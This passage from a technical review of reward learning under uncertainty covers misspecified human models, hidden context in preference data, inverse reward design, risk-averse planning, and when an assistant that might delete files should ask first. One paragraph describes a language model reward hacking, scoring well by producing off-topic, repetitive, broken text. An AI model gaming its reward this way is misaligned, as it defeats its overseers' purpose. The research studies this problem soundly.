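The disk assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose the owner once had to clear an old computer with a program that could only delete everything old. The owner had no other option under either hypothesis, so the probability of H1 should stay at 0.6. But the assistant assumes that the owner could also have taken the careful or the middle action, with the usual rewards and β = 0.1. It therefore calculates that the owner would delete everything with probability 0.47 under H1 and 0.03 under H2. The assistant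 raises the probability of H1 to 0.96 and deletes everything on the new disk too, which loses 8.6.

Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four grid worlds with patches of lava. A simulated person chose the best route from one random set, while the robot assumed the person was choosing from a different set. The table shows how much less reward the robot earned, on average over 24 cases, than a robot that knew the person's real options.

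| Routes the robot assumed | Could the person choose the best route? | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, and a single case accounts for half of the total loss in the last row. Such cases arise when the person has only bad routes and picks the least bad. If the robot's set contains that route but nothing worse, the robot concludes that the person wanted a long walk through lava, which is the opposite of the truth.

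The first two rows mirror each other because the robot's set in one case can be the person's set in another. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss is zero when each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse and the person would choose the same route from either set. They acknowledge that random sets are unrealistic. In practice, the errors are unlikely to cancel out exactly, since people overlook options that a designer can easily list.

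They suggest assuming a large set, which makes the disastrous last row less likely. In their experiments, assuming too many routes also tended to make the robot underconfident, while assuming too few tended to make it overconfident. The disk assistant, however, became overconfident by assuming too many options, so the pattern isn't general. A broad posterior also doesn't guarantee a good decision. When a simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, the robot became underconfident and still lost 0.666.

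### Treating bias as noise

Random mistakes tend to cancel out, but a bias pushes the posterior in the same direction with every choice. Most methods that learn from pairs of short clips assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how close the actions come to the best possible ones. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before it hits, while the other shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. Most people would probably prefer the escape, even though only that clip contains a penalty for touching the wall.

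Suppose scraping a wall has a true reward of −1, but the learner starts out thinking +1 is equally likely. If it considers only total reward, then after a person chooses the escape five times, it is 99.3% sure that people like scraping walls. Assuming β = 0.2 instead of 1 only delays this until the 25th choice.

Knox and colleagues found that their model predicted real people's preferences better than the total-reward model did, and that it led to better policies. They also proved that, given unlimited preferences, their model identifies a reward with the right optimal policies, whereas the total-reward model can fail even when people's preferences fit it exactly. However, their model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which they are less likely to do in unfamiliar tasks.

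Estimating β can reduce the effect of some biases. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* simulated people who were both short-sighted and too focused on the most intense moments of an experience. On a scale where 0 is the best possible policy and 1 is no better than random, the learner's loss was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with an estimated β and 0.05 with the true model of the biases. But estimating β didn't help with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. No single error rate described their behaviour across different rewards.

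A learner can sometimes infer what a person wants even when the person makes systematic errors. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) consider a doctor who has to decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The probability at which the doctor starts treating reveals how bad they consider a needless treatment compared with a missed heart attack. The learner can recover this preference exactly even if the doctor ignores some test results, provided that the learner knows which ones or that the possible decision rules meet a smoothness condition. The cases must include some uncertain ones, because any doctor would make the same decision when the diagnosis is obvious.

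### Treating many people as one

Most reward models for language learn from many annotators without knowing who made which judgement. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the judgements but isn't an input to the reward model "hidden context". They prove that with unlimited data on all pairs, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory:

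$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of possible responses. The Borda count is the average probability that a response beats the others, so it depends on how often people prefer the response, not on how much it matters to them.

One example from the literature is a chatbot that helps students apply to college and can mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit from reading about the grant, while the rest gain 10. Mentioning it is worth 1.2 units on average but loses 80% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model therefore puts the reward for mentioning the grant 1.39 units below the reward for leaving it out (ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39). After 1,000 comparisons, a Bayesian learner with a nearly flat prior would assign 95% probability to a difference between −1.54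 and −1.23. The model treats every comparison as coming from a single person who doesn't want to hear about grants, so it counts the low-income students' preferences as that person's occasional mistakes.

Averaging is harmless if hidden context adds the same kind of noise to every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the learned reward then ranks responses by their average value. But they also prove that no method can always recover this ranking from anonymous comparisons alone, however many there are.

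They propose giving each response a distribution of rewards instead of one score. In one version the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the probability that response a beats response b is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. These variances represent disagreement in the data, so unlike epistemic uncertainty, they needn't shrink as the data grow.

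The researchers tested this on a dataset in which annotators had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They measured the share of the variation in reward that came from differences between responses rather than from hidden context. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two together. A second version of the method, which divides the reward scale into categories, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower values for the combined data suggest that the method can detect mixed criteria. But a single value means little, since 0.53 was both the first version's result for the combined data and the second version's result for the harmlessness data alone.

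They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A "cautious" score is the 1st percentile of a response's reward distribution.

| Reward model trained on both kinds of data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, ordinary score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
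| Categories, ordinary score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categories, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning the distributions didn't help by itself, and with ordinary scores the models did worse than the standard one. The benefit came from using the spread to penalise responses on which the two criteria conflicted, though this lowered accuracy by about two points.

### How accurate does the model of the person have to be?

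Two lines of theory ask how much error a reward learner can tolerate in its model of the person. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a behavioural model as a function that turns a reward function into a policy. Let f be the learner's model and g the way the person really behaves. The central condition for f to be robust to this error is

$$f(r_1) = g(r_2) \;\Rightarrow\; r_1 \equiv r_2$$

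If the person's true reward is r₂, the learner sees the policy g(r₂) and infers a reward r₁ that would produce the same policy under f. r₁ ≡ r₂ means the two rewards are interchangeable for the purpose at hand, for instance because they have the same optimal policies. The definition also requires that f would work if it were correct, and that f can reproduce any behaviour g produces.

By this standard, the Boltzmann-rational model is robust to many errors about how people choose. It leads to the right optimal policies for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Suppose someone takes the best of three actions 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. With β = 1, the learner infers that the best action is worth ln(0.9/0.05) ≈ 2.9 units more than either alternative. In fact, one alternative may be almost as good as the best action and the other disastrous,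 but the learner still identifies the best action. If the learned reward must also rank all other policies correctly, the model is robust only to a wrong value of β. A model that assumes perfect choices is not robust to any error.

None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor, except in environments where actions have no effect on what happens next. Suppose a person can have 1 unit now or 3 units after ten steps, and short-sightedly discounts by a factor of 0.8 per step. The larger reward feels worth only 0.32, so the person takes the smaller one. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.98 concludes that the later reward is worth less than 1.22, and more observations make it more certain of this. If the learner considers a rich enough set of reward functions, one of them will fit the short-sighted behaviour perfectly.

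This first analysis doesn't distinguish small errors in the reward from large ones. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the size of these errors and concluded that even a very mildly misspecified model of human choice can produce very large errors.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a similar worst-case result but were more optimistic about ordinary cases. They measured error in the human model by the KL divergence between real and assumed behaviour. They proved that for any dataset of continuous actions, there is a possible human whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the learner's model but whose reward is very far from the one with the highest likelihood.

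In a slightly altered version of their example, a person picks a number a between 0 and 1, and its reward is a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ). High numbers are best if θ is near 1, and low numbers are best if it is near 0. The learner sees the person choose 0.99 once and infers that θ is near 1. In fact θ is near 0, but this person is a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number from an interval around 0.99 that is 10⁻¹² wide. The person still picks from that interval only about six times in 10,000, so the KL divergence between the person's actual choices and the model's predictions is just 0.012.

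This example is much less damaging to a learner that keeps its whole posterior. The choice of 0.99 is only about 2.7 times as probable when θ is near 1 as when it is near 0, so the learner would remain quite unsure. It would become confident only after many such choices, which this person would almost never make.

Hong and colleagues also give a condition that rules out such cases. As a function of the reward's parameters, the log-probability of every action must curve downwards by at least some amount c. Let D be the KL divergence between real and assumed behaviour at the true parameters θ*, averaged over the situations the person encounters. With unlimited data, the average negative log-likelihood at θ* is at most D above its minimum, which is at the learner's estimate θ̂. Because of the curvature, it must also be at least c/2 times the squared distance above that minimum. Therefore

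$$\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2D}{c}$$

With D = 0.01 and c = 0.5, the estimate is off by at most 0.2. If the choices reveal less about the reward and c is only 0.005, the estimate can be off by as much as 2. If two rewards predict the same choices, c is zero and the bound doesn't limit the error.

Even a small error can be large compared with the posterior's width. After 10,000 choices with a curvature of 0.5, the posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.014, so an error of 0.2 would be about 14 standard deviations. The bound limits the learner's error but doesn't prevent false certainty.

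The condition fails in some simple tasks. In a 3 × 3 grid, for example, moving up may be the best action when a reward parameter is low or high but not when it is in between. Yet the learned reward became more accurate as the model of the person improved, both in experiments with simulated biases and with the pooled behaviour of ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. These tests are encouraging but easy, because the learner had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad. With a richer set of rewards, there are more ways to mistake an error in the model for a preference.

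### Letting unexplained behaviour lower confidence

A learner can also infer β together with the reward. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use

$$P(r, \beta \mid D) \propto P(D \mid r, \beta)\, P(r, \beta)$$

All the candidate rewards must have the same overall size, because doubling a reward has the same effect as doubling β. If no candidate explains the behaviour well, the learner shifts probability to low values of β, where choices are nearly random and provide little evidence about the reward. Its belief about the reward then stays close to the prior.

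Suppose a learner considers two rewards equally likely, one that values A one unit above B and one that values B one unit above A. It also gives equal prior probability to β = 0, where people answer at random, and β = 3, where they answer carefully. People then prefer A in six of ten comparisons. If β were fixed at 3, the reward that favours A would have a probability of 0.998. When the learner also infers β, this probability is only 0.501, because a careful person would hardly ever answer so inconsistently. Inferring β also makes learning slower when people really are careful. It takes five answers in a row for A to raise the probability above 0.95, compared with one when β is fixed at 3.

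Bobu and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot arm that moves cups from a shelf to a table. The robot considers three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. When a simulated demonstration kept the cup close to the table, the robot became confident of the right reward. A real person's less precise demonstration led it to the same reward, but with less confidence. Another demonstration kept the cup away from a person's body. Distance from the body wasn't one of the features, and the robot's belief spread almost evenly over all the rewards.

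This works only if the behaviour looks inconsistent to the learner. If someone consistently prefers the car that scraped the wall, the learner will infer that people like scrapes and that they choose carefully. The researchers acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise, and that this becomes more likely as its set of rewards grows. Only more varied input would then expose the problem.

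### Combining sources that conflict

What people say and what they do may suggest different rewards. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) give the example of Alice, who asks an assistant for the shortest flight but has usually chosen cheap ones. The flights cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours respectively. Her request suggests a reward of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, while her past choices suggest −9 per dollar and −1 per hour.

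The standard Bayesian approach multiplies the two likelihoods. If each source's weights are the true weights plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the prior is flat, the posterior is centred on −5 for both weights with a standard deviation of 0.71. Each source's weights are more than five standard deviations from that centre. The assistant would be about 92% sure that Alice should take the $2 flight, which isn't the best choice under either source's weights. The posterior would be just as narrow if the sources had agreed, so the conflict doesn't make the assistant less confident.

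Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD). It simulates the behaviour that each source's reward would produce, mixes the two behaviours in random proportions and finds a reward that explains the mixture. Repeating this gives a distribution over rewards. If both sources lead to the same behaviour in some respect, every reward in the distribution preserves it. An agent that follows any of these rewards does at least as well as it would with the worse of the two sources. But when the sources disagree about several features, MIRD can leave out intermediate trade-offs, so Alice's assistant might never consider the flights that offer them.

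A variant called MIRD-IF also includes rewards that take some weights from one source and some from the other. For Alice, these include a reward with a weight of −1 on both dollars and hours, which makes the $2 flight best without ruling out the others. The assistant can then ask her which trade-off she wants.

MIRD-IF covers a wider range of possible preferences than MIRD, which makes the agent slower to act. In a simulated kitchen, one source strongly favoured cake and the other toast, and both mildly favoured pasta. Cake and toast both require dough, while pasta uses the flour directly. MIRD covered only behaviour between making cake and making toast, so the robot could safely start making dough. MIRD-IF also covered the possibility that both strong preferences were mistaken and pasta was best, so the robot left the flour untouched.

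## What is lost when the learned reward is used in new situations?

Even with a perfect model of human choice, a learner gets information only about the kinds of situation in which it has seen people choose. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps a robot takes on grass, dirt or lava. If no training map contains lava, every path has a lava count of zero, so lava weights of 0, −20 and −20,000 all fit the data equally well. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, the posterior for that weight is the same as its prior. A point estimate must still include a single lava weight, with no indication that it is a guess.

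The silent features can be more ordinary than lava. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" almost always lead to the same behaviour. If returns run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the training mazes, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return, and ordinary training may never correct this. In a new set of mazes where the cheese is always elsewhere, the mouse could lose nearly all of the available return.

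Keeping a distribution over rewards helps only if the distribution is wide in unfamiliar states. Bajgar and colleagues train a neural network to represent the posterior, but the training shapes the posterior only in the states they supply. They therefore recommend adding states that the expert never visited, because a measure of uncertainty is most useful there.

### Treating a stated reward as evidence

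Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied this reasoning to rewards that people write by hand. In their example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward function works well when she tests it on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot then encounters lava, which she never thought about. Inverse reward design treats her stated reward as evidence about the reward she intended, and assumes only that it leads to good behaviour on the maps she had in mind.

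Let w be the intended weights and v the stated ones. Let φ(v) be the feature counts the robot would collect, on average, if it followed v on the training map. The likelihood is then

$$P(v \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \varphi(v)}}{\sum_{v'} e^{\beta\, w \cdot \varphi(v')}}$$

This is the Boltzmann-rational formula again, with whole reward functions as the options. Alice is more likely to write down a reward if the resulting behaviour scores well by her true standards, and β sets how reliably she chooses such a reward. Since φ(v) has a lava count of zero for every v, the lava weight has no effect on the likelihood. Her silence about lava is therefore not evidence that she doesn't mind it.

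The same formula applies to rewards that rely on a correlation that no longer holds in the new situation. Suppose two sensors both recognise the target on every training map. A reward can put all its weight on the first sensor, all on the second, or half on each. All three rewards produce the same behaviour on the training maps, so the likelihood can't distinguish them. But they assign different values to a new cell that one sensor reads as the target and the other reads as grass.

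The sum in the denominator is hard to compute because it runs over every reward Alice could have written, and each one requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One samples a limited number of possible rewards and solves the planning problem for each. The other replaces the sum over rewards with a sum over paths. In effect, the robot works out what Alice's reward would make it do on the training map, pretends it has watched an expert do this β times, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Trusting the designer too much therefore has the same effect as counting the disk owner's copied remark ten times, as the assistant did.

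### Planning for the worst case

A robot that maximised expected reward would use only the mean of the posterior it had inferred, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot plan for the worst case instead.

In a simple example, a robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching a target and loses 1 for each step. The short route takes five steps and crosses one tile of an unknown kind, while the long route takes seven steps and crosses only familiar tiles. The unknown tile is worth either −20 or +20, with equal probability, so its posterior mean is zero. The expected reward is 5 for the short route and 3 for the long one. A robot that maximises expected reward takes the short route, and would do so even if the tile were worth −20,000 or +20,000. A worst-case planner takes the long route, because the short one could yield −15.

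Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew a set of weights W from the posterior and compared two ways of planning for the worst of them:

$$\max_{\xi}\; \min_{w \in W} \sum_{s \in \xi} w \cdot \varphi(s) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_{\xi} \sum_{s \in \xi}\; \min_{w \in W} w \cdot \varphi(s)$$

Here ξ is a path and s a state on it. The first version finds the single worst reward function for the whole path. The second is more cautious because it can use a different reward function at every step. It was also substantially more robust in a preliminary comparison. The researchers suspect this is because they had only a limited sample of rewards. The first version needs one sampled reward that is bad for every dangerous kind of tile, while the second can take the worst value for each kind from a different sample.

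### The Lavaland experiment

*Inverse Reward Design* tested its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The paper compared how often its robot and one that took the stated reward literally entered lava, measured as a share of runs.

In one version of the test, the robot had a direct indicator for each kind of terrain. In another, it had two sensors whose readings stopped matching when lava appeared. In two harder versions, it received only 50 numbers per cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. For one of these, the designer trained a reward predictor directly on the numbers, using 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. For the other, the designer built a classifier with only those three categories and assigned a reward to each.

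The robot that used inverse reward design entered lava much less often than the literal robot when it had terrain indicators or sensors, or when the designer worked from the raw numbers. The classifier made the task much harder for both robots. The classifier had to label each lava cell as dirt, grass or target, and if it labeled even one as a target, the literal robot had a reason to go there.

The results support combining a posterior with worst-case planning, but they don't show how much each part contributed, because the experiment didn't include a robot that planned with the posterior mean. The test also favoured caution, since every unfamiliar tile was deadly and a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as carefully. If the unknown tile in the two-route example turns out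 to be worth +20, going around it gives up 22.

### The worst case compared with what?

Worst-case planning also depends on each reward function's zero point, which choices don't reveal. Adding the same amount to every reward under H1 never changes what a learner that maximises the mean will choose, but it can change the worst case. The table shows this for an assistant that faces the full disk and must pick one action. Each row uses a different reference point for the rewards and lists, for each action, the lower of its rewards under H1 and H2.

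| Reference point | Fast | Careful | Middle | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original zero | −20 | 0 | 6 | Middle |
| The careful action | −30 | 0 | −4 | Careful |
| The fast action | 0 | −10 | −3 | Fast |
| The best action under each hypothesis | −30 | −10 | −4 | Middle |

If an assistant compares every option against a baseline of deleting all the old files, deletion counts as the safe choice because it can never do worse than the baseline. Choosing it loses 8.6 in expected reward.

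Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised this problem and tried three reference points: the robot's starting state, the average features it met in training, and a measure of the overall reward available on the map. The training average worked best. They thought this was because there was usually a test path resembling the training paths, and they expected the right choice to vary from case to case. They compared the three on the two simpler versions of Lavaland before the main experiment, so the method was partly tuned to those versions. The follow-up *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) still lists a set of baseline features as one of several options for cautious planning.

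The last row of the table measures regret, which is how far the mouse's return falls short of the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues train the mouse on mazes that an adversary chooses to maximise regret, so a mouse that ignores the cheese soon faces mazes with the cheese far from the corner. They prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest achievable, its return is within the same margin of the best policy's in every mix of the available mazes. The guarantee doesn't hold for worst-case return, because an adversary that minimises return may pick mazes in which even the best mouse does badly. In their experiments, current regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes produced mice that went to the corner.

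The method assumes a reliable reward signal in the unusual mazes. A reward learner doesn't have one, so searching for high regret can show where its candidate rewards disagree but not which one is right.

### Judging a policy by its bad cases

The single worst reward function may be extremely improbable, so a less drastic approach is to consider how probable large losses are under the posterior. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) sample reward functions from the posterior and calculate how far a policy falls short of the best possible return under each. They sort these losses and report the 95th percentile, known in finance as the value at risk, with a small allowance for the limited number of samples.

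In tests on 200 random grid worlds, with different numbers of demonstrations, their bound exceeded the true loss 98% of the time on average. An earlier theoretical bound would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to be as tight as theirs was after one. They also ranked three simulated drivers using 100 steps from a demonstrator who avoided other cars and changed lanes at random. The table compares their bound with one that assumes the worst possible reward function, regardless of its probability.

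| Driver | Collisions | Bound from the posterior | Bound from the worst reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last because that driver used the lanes differently from the demonstrator. Cars are in lanes far more often than they collide, so the most damaging reward function is one based on lane use, even though the posterior gives such a function a low probability.

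These bounds are only as reliable as the posterior they are computed from. When the demonstrator took random actions 20% of the time, the bounds remained accurate as long as the assumed rationality coefficient was between 1 and 10. With a coefficient of 50, the learner gave the demonstrations too much weight, and the bound was often below the true loss.

Brown and colleagues applied the idea to Atari games with a method called Bayesian reward extrapolation, or Bayesian REX. In Beam Rider, the idle policy that had beaten the real players on mean predicted return had a 5th percentile predicted return of −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the best of the partly trained players and 7.9 for the worst, so looking at the bad cases exposed it. Its long games had raised its mean but also increased the uncertainty about its return.

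Breakout shows the weakness of this test. The table gives the predicted returns before and after the researchers added two ranked games, one from each of the last two policies.

| Policy | Actual score | Mean before | 5th percentile before | Mean after | 5th percentile after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best partly trained player | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Trained on the MAP reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
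| Never releases the ball | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

At first, the useless policy ranked far above the excellent one at the 5th percentile. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so no demonstration had reached the top layers of bricks, and the posterior still gave some probability to hitting them being bad. The excellent policy's low percentile reflected unfamiliarity rather than poor play. Ranking the two new games corrected both predictions, which isn't surprising because the games came from the policies being tested.

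### Trading the average against the tail

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, went from judging policies to choosing them. Their objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\psi(\pi, r)\big] + (1 - \lambda)\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[\psi(\pi, r)\big]$$

where ψ is the policy's return under reward r, or its return minus the demonstrator's. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average over the worst cases. With α = 0.95, these are the worst 5% of the posterior. Setting λ = 1 gives planning with the mean reward, and λ = 0 considers only the tail. Unlike the plain value at risk, this objective leads to a linear program that a computer can solve efficiently for small known environments. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extended it to continuous actions and unknown dynamics.

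In one test, a factory decides when to replace the parts of an ageing machine. Doing nothing is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive, especially for old machines. The policy that maximizes the mean reward never replaces anything, while the policy that considers only the worst cases always replaces parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in machines at the two middle stages. Policies that balance these two goals give up a little expected return for a large improvement in the worst cases.

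Whether a robot compared its return with the demonstrator's also affected its route. A demonstration on a grid of white and red cells suggested that red was worse than white, but not how much worse. With λ = 0, a robot that considered only its own return took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might also be bad and the shortcut avoided several of them. A robot that considered its return minus the demonstrator's avoided red completely.

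Brown, Niekum and Petrik found that their method beat two earlier ones on both expected return and tail risk, but they scored every method on the posterior that theirs had optimised against. The comparison therefore shows that the optimisation works, but doesn't show whether the demonstrator would be pleased with the resulting behaviour.

The choice of λ can change which action the disk assistant takes. If the assistant measures rewards against the careful action, the middle action has a mean of 2.6 and a tail of −4, so it scores 6.6λ − 4. The assistant therefore switches to the careful action when λ is below about 0.61, and gives up 2.6 in expected reward. The posterior doesn't determine λ. The researchers expect λ to vary with the task, since a self-driving car should treat a strange object in the road as a hazard, while a robot vacuum cleaner faces less risk from an unfamiliar floor pattern.

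### Gathering evidence where it is missing

Much recent work tries to narrow the posterior in the right places. Bou and colleagues trained a language model on the posterior mean reward after each of five rounds of comparisons. The mean from the first round led to reward hacking, in which the model scored well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Its answers drifted off topic, repeated themselves and broke off, which kept toxic words out but made the text useless. Training was unstable, and toxicity ended up higher than with the later rewards. The means from rounds two to five produced relevant, fluent answers.

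The experiment compares less evidence with more, and every model in it was trained on a mean reward, so it doesn't show whether keeping uncertainty would help. A cautious reward from the first round might have prevented the hacking, or it might have taught the model to stay close to its original answers.

Bou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of the inferred reward and a text's distance from the training data, and conclude that the uncertainty is a reliable sign of unfamiliar inputs. Some correlation follows from the method itself, because with a linear reward, a bell-shaped posterior and standardised features, the variance is a weighted sum of squared features and the distance is roughly one too. The variance can help identify unusual texts, but the correlation doesn't show that the inferred reward is wrong on them.

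More evidence about the reward helps most when it comes from different environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a method that combines the separate rewards a designer writes for several environments into one posterior over the true reward. The robot then plans with the posterior mean. This avoids worst-case planning, but the value of anything absent from all the environments remains unknown.

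In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the dynamics (the rules for how actions change the world) under which it watches the expert. It first gathers demonstrations under each available set of dynamics, then chooses those it expects to reduce its uncertainty about the reward most. This took significantly fewer demonstrations, and the guarantees on how well the reward transfers hold for any dynamics. A learner that had discarded its uncertainty after the first phase could not choose demonstrations this way. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a related case, in which drivers give demonstrations on a test track and the car will later drive in a city. It shows the value of taking the city into account while learning from the track, instead of learning a reward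 first and transferring it afterwards.

A system can't always get the evidence in time, but refusing to infer a reward isn't a safe default either. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) considers a system that instead copies the expert's actions and acts at random in states the expert never visited. Its behaviour can be meaningless in a new environment and may break constraints that apply there.

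### What justifies caution?

Uncertainty alone is no reason to avoid the unknown tile. If −20 and +20 really are equally likely and only expected reward matters, the robot that maximises the mean is right, and the cautious robot loses 2 on every trip.

One possible justification for caution is that unfamiliar things are more often bad than good. Someone who has arranged a house or a disk to suit themselves may well find most unplanned changes unwelcome. The robot should go around if the probability that the tile is worth −20 is above 0.55. The size of the harm can matter as much as its probability. If the tile has a 1% chance of being worth −1,000 and is otherwise harmless, its mean is −10, which easily justifies two extra steps. In both cases the robot can maximise expected reward and still be careful, provided that its prior describes these dangers, which the symmetric prior in the two-route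 example does not.

The learned reward may also leave out the person's dislike of gambles. The scale of a reward inferred from comparisons depends on how consistently people choose, and consistent choices need not reveal which risks they would accept. A parameter such as λ could represent this aversion to risk, but the system would have to learn it as another preference. If the reward already reflects the person's choices between gambles, adding λ counts their aversion to risk twice.

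A learner may also need to be cautious because its posterior could be wrong. Hahami and colleagues get a cautious rule only after introducing an adversary that may replace the posterior with a worse one, subject to a penalty that grows with the distance between the two, and someone has to choose the size of that penalty. This kind of caution can help. If the disk assistant wrongly gives H1 a probability of 0.95, maximising the mean leads it to delete everything, while a worst-case planner that uses the original zero ignores the probabilities and takes the middle action. But the planner must have H2 among its samples, and ten draws from this posterior would miss H2 60% of the time. If the learner's hypotheses don't include H2 at all, caution over the posterior won't protect the files.

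Caution could also fade as the learner finds out more. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) proposes an agent that guards against a range of possible dynamics. The range shrinks as the agent becomes more certain, so its behaviour moves gradually from worst-case planning to ordinary reward maximisation. This suits uncertainty about the environment, because the agent can see what its actions do. But a robot that crossed the unknown tile would not learn whether its owner minded unless the owner responded in some way.

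## What is lost when a learner that could ask or be stopped is already sure?

When a learner can ask a question, or a person can stop it, replacing the posterior with its mean loses information it needs, because the learner's uncertainty also determines whether it waits for the person.

### What a question is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from learning more before acting. For a question that reveals the true hypothesis, it is

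$$\mathrm{VOI} = \sum_h p(h)\, \max_a r_h(a) \;-\; \max_a \sum_h p(h)\, r_h(a)$$

The learner picks its action after hearing the answer in the first term and without an answer in the second. The difference can't be negative, because the learner can ignore the answer. In the disk example, the best action under either hypothesis is worth 10. Without an answer, the best action is the middle one, worth 6.6, so the answer is worth 3.4. Asking subtracts 1 from the 10, so it yields 9.

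Asking yields 9 whatever the probability p of H1 is. The fast action yields 30p − 20, which exceeds 9 only when p is above 29/30, or about 0.967. The careful action is better than asking when p is below 0.1. The assistant should ask when p is between these two values. The middle action is worth at most 7, so the assistant never has a reason to take it.

The table shows what different assistants do when the calibrated probability of H1 is 0.6.

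| What the assistant uses | Does it ask? | True expected reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calibrated posterior | Yes | 9 | 0 |
| A posterior inflated to 0.95 | Yes | 9 | 0 |
| Only the posterior mean reward | No | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| A posterior inflated to 0.983 | No | −2 | 11 |
| Only the most probable reward, H1 | No | −2 | 11 |

Using the mean reward function now loses 2.4, because an assistant with a single reward function has no competing hypotheses for an answer to distinguish, so it calculates a penalty for asking and no benefit.

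Being able to ask also protects against moderate overconfidence. An assistant with a probability of 0.95 values the answer at 1.5, so it asks and learns the truth. When the assistant can ask, it takes nine copies of the owner's remark, instead of six, to make it delete everything. At ten copies the probability is 0.983 and the answer seems worth only 0.51, so the assistant deletes everything without asking. Its loss is now 11 instead of 8.6, because it also missed the chance to ask.

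Too much doubt does less harm than too much certainty in this example. If the calibrated probability were 0.99, an assistant that asked anyway would lose 0.7, and it can never lose more than 1 by asking an unnecessary question. These losses still add up to a large total if the assistant asks about every file.

A calibrated assistant may also have good reason not to ask. If the owner's answer is right only 80% of the time, asking yields 6.04 after the penalty for asking, so the middle action is better. At 90%, asking yields 7.2 and is again the better choice.

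### Letting a person say no

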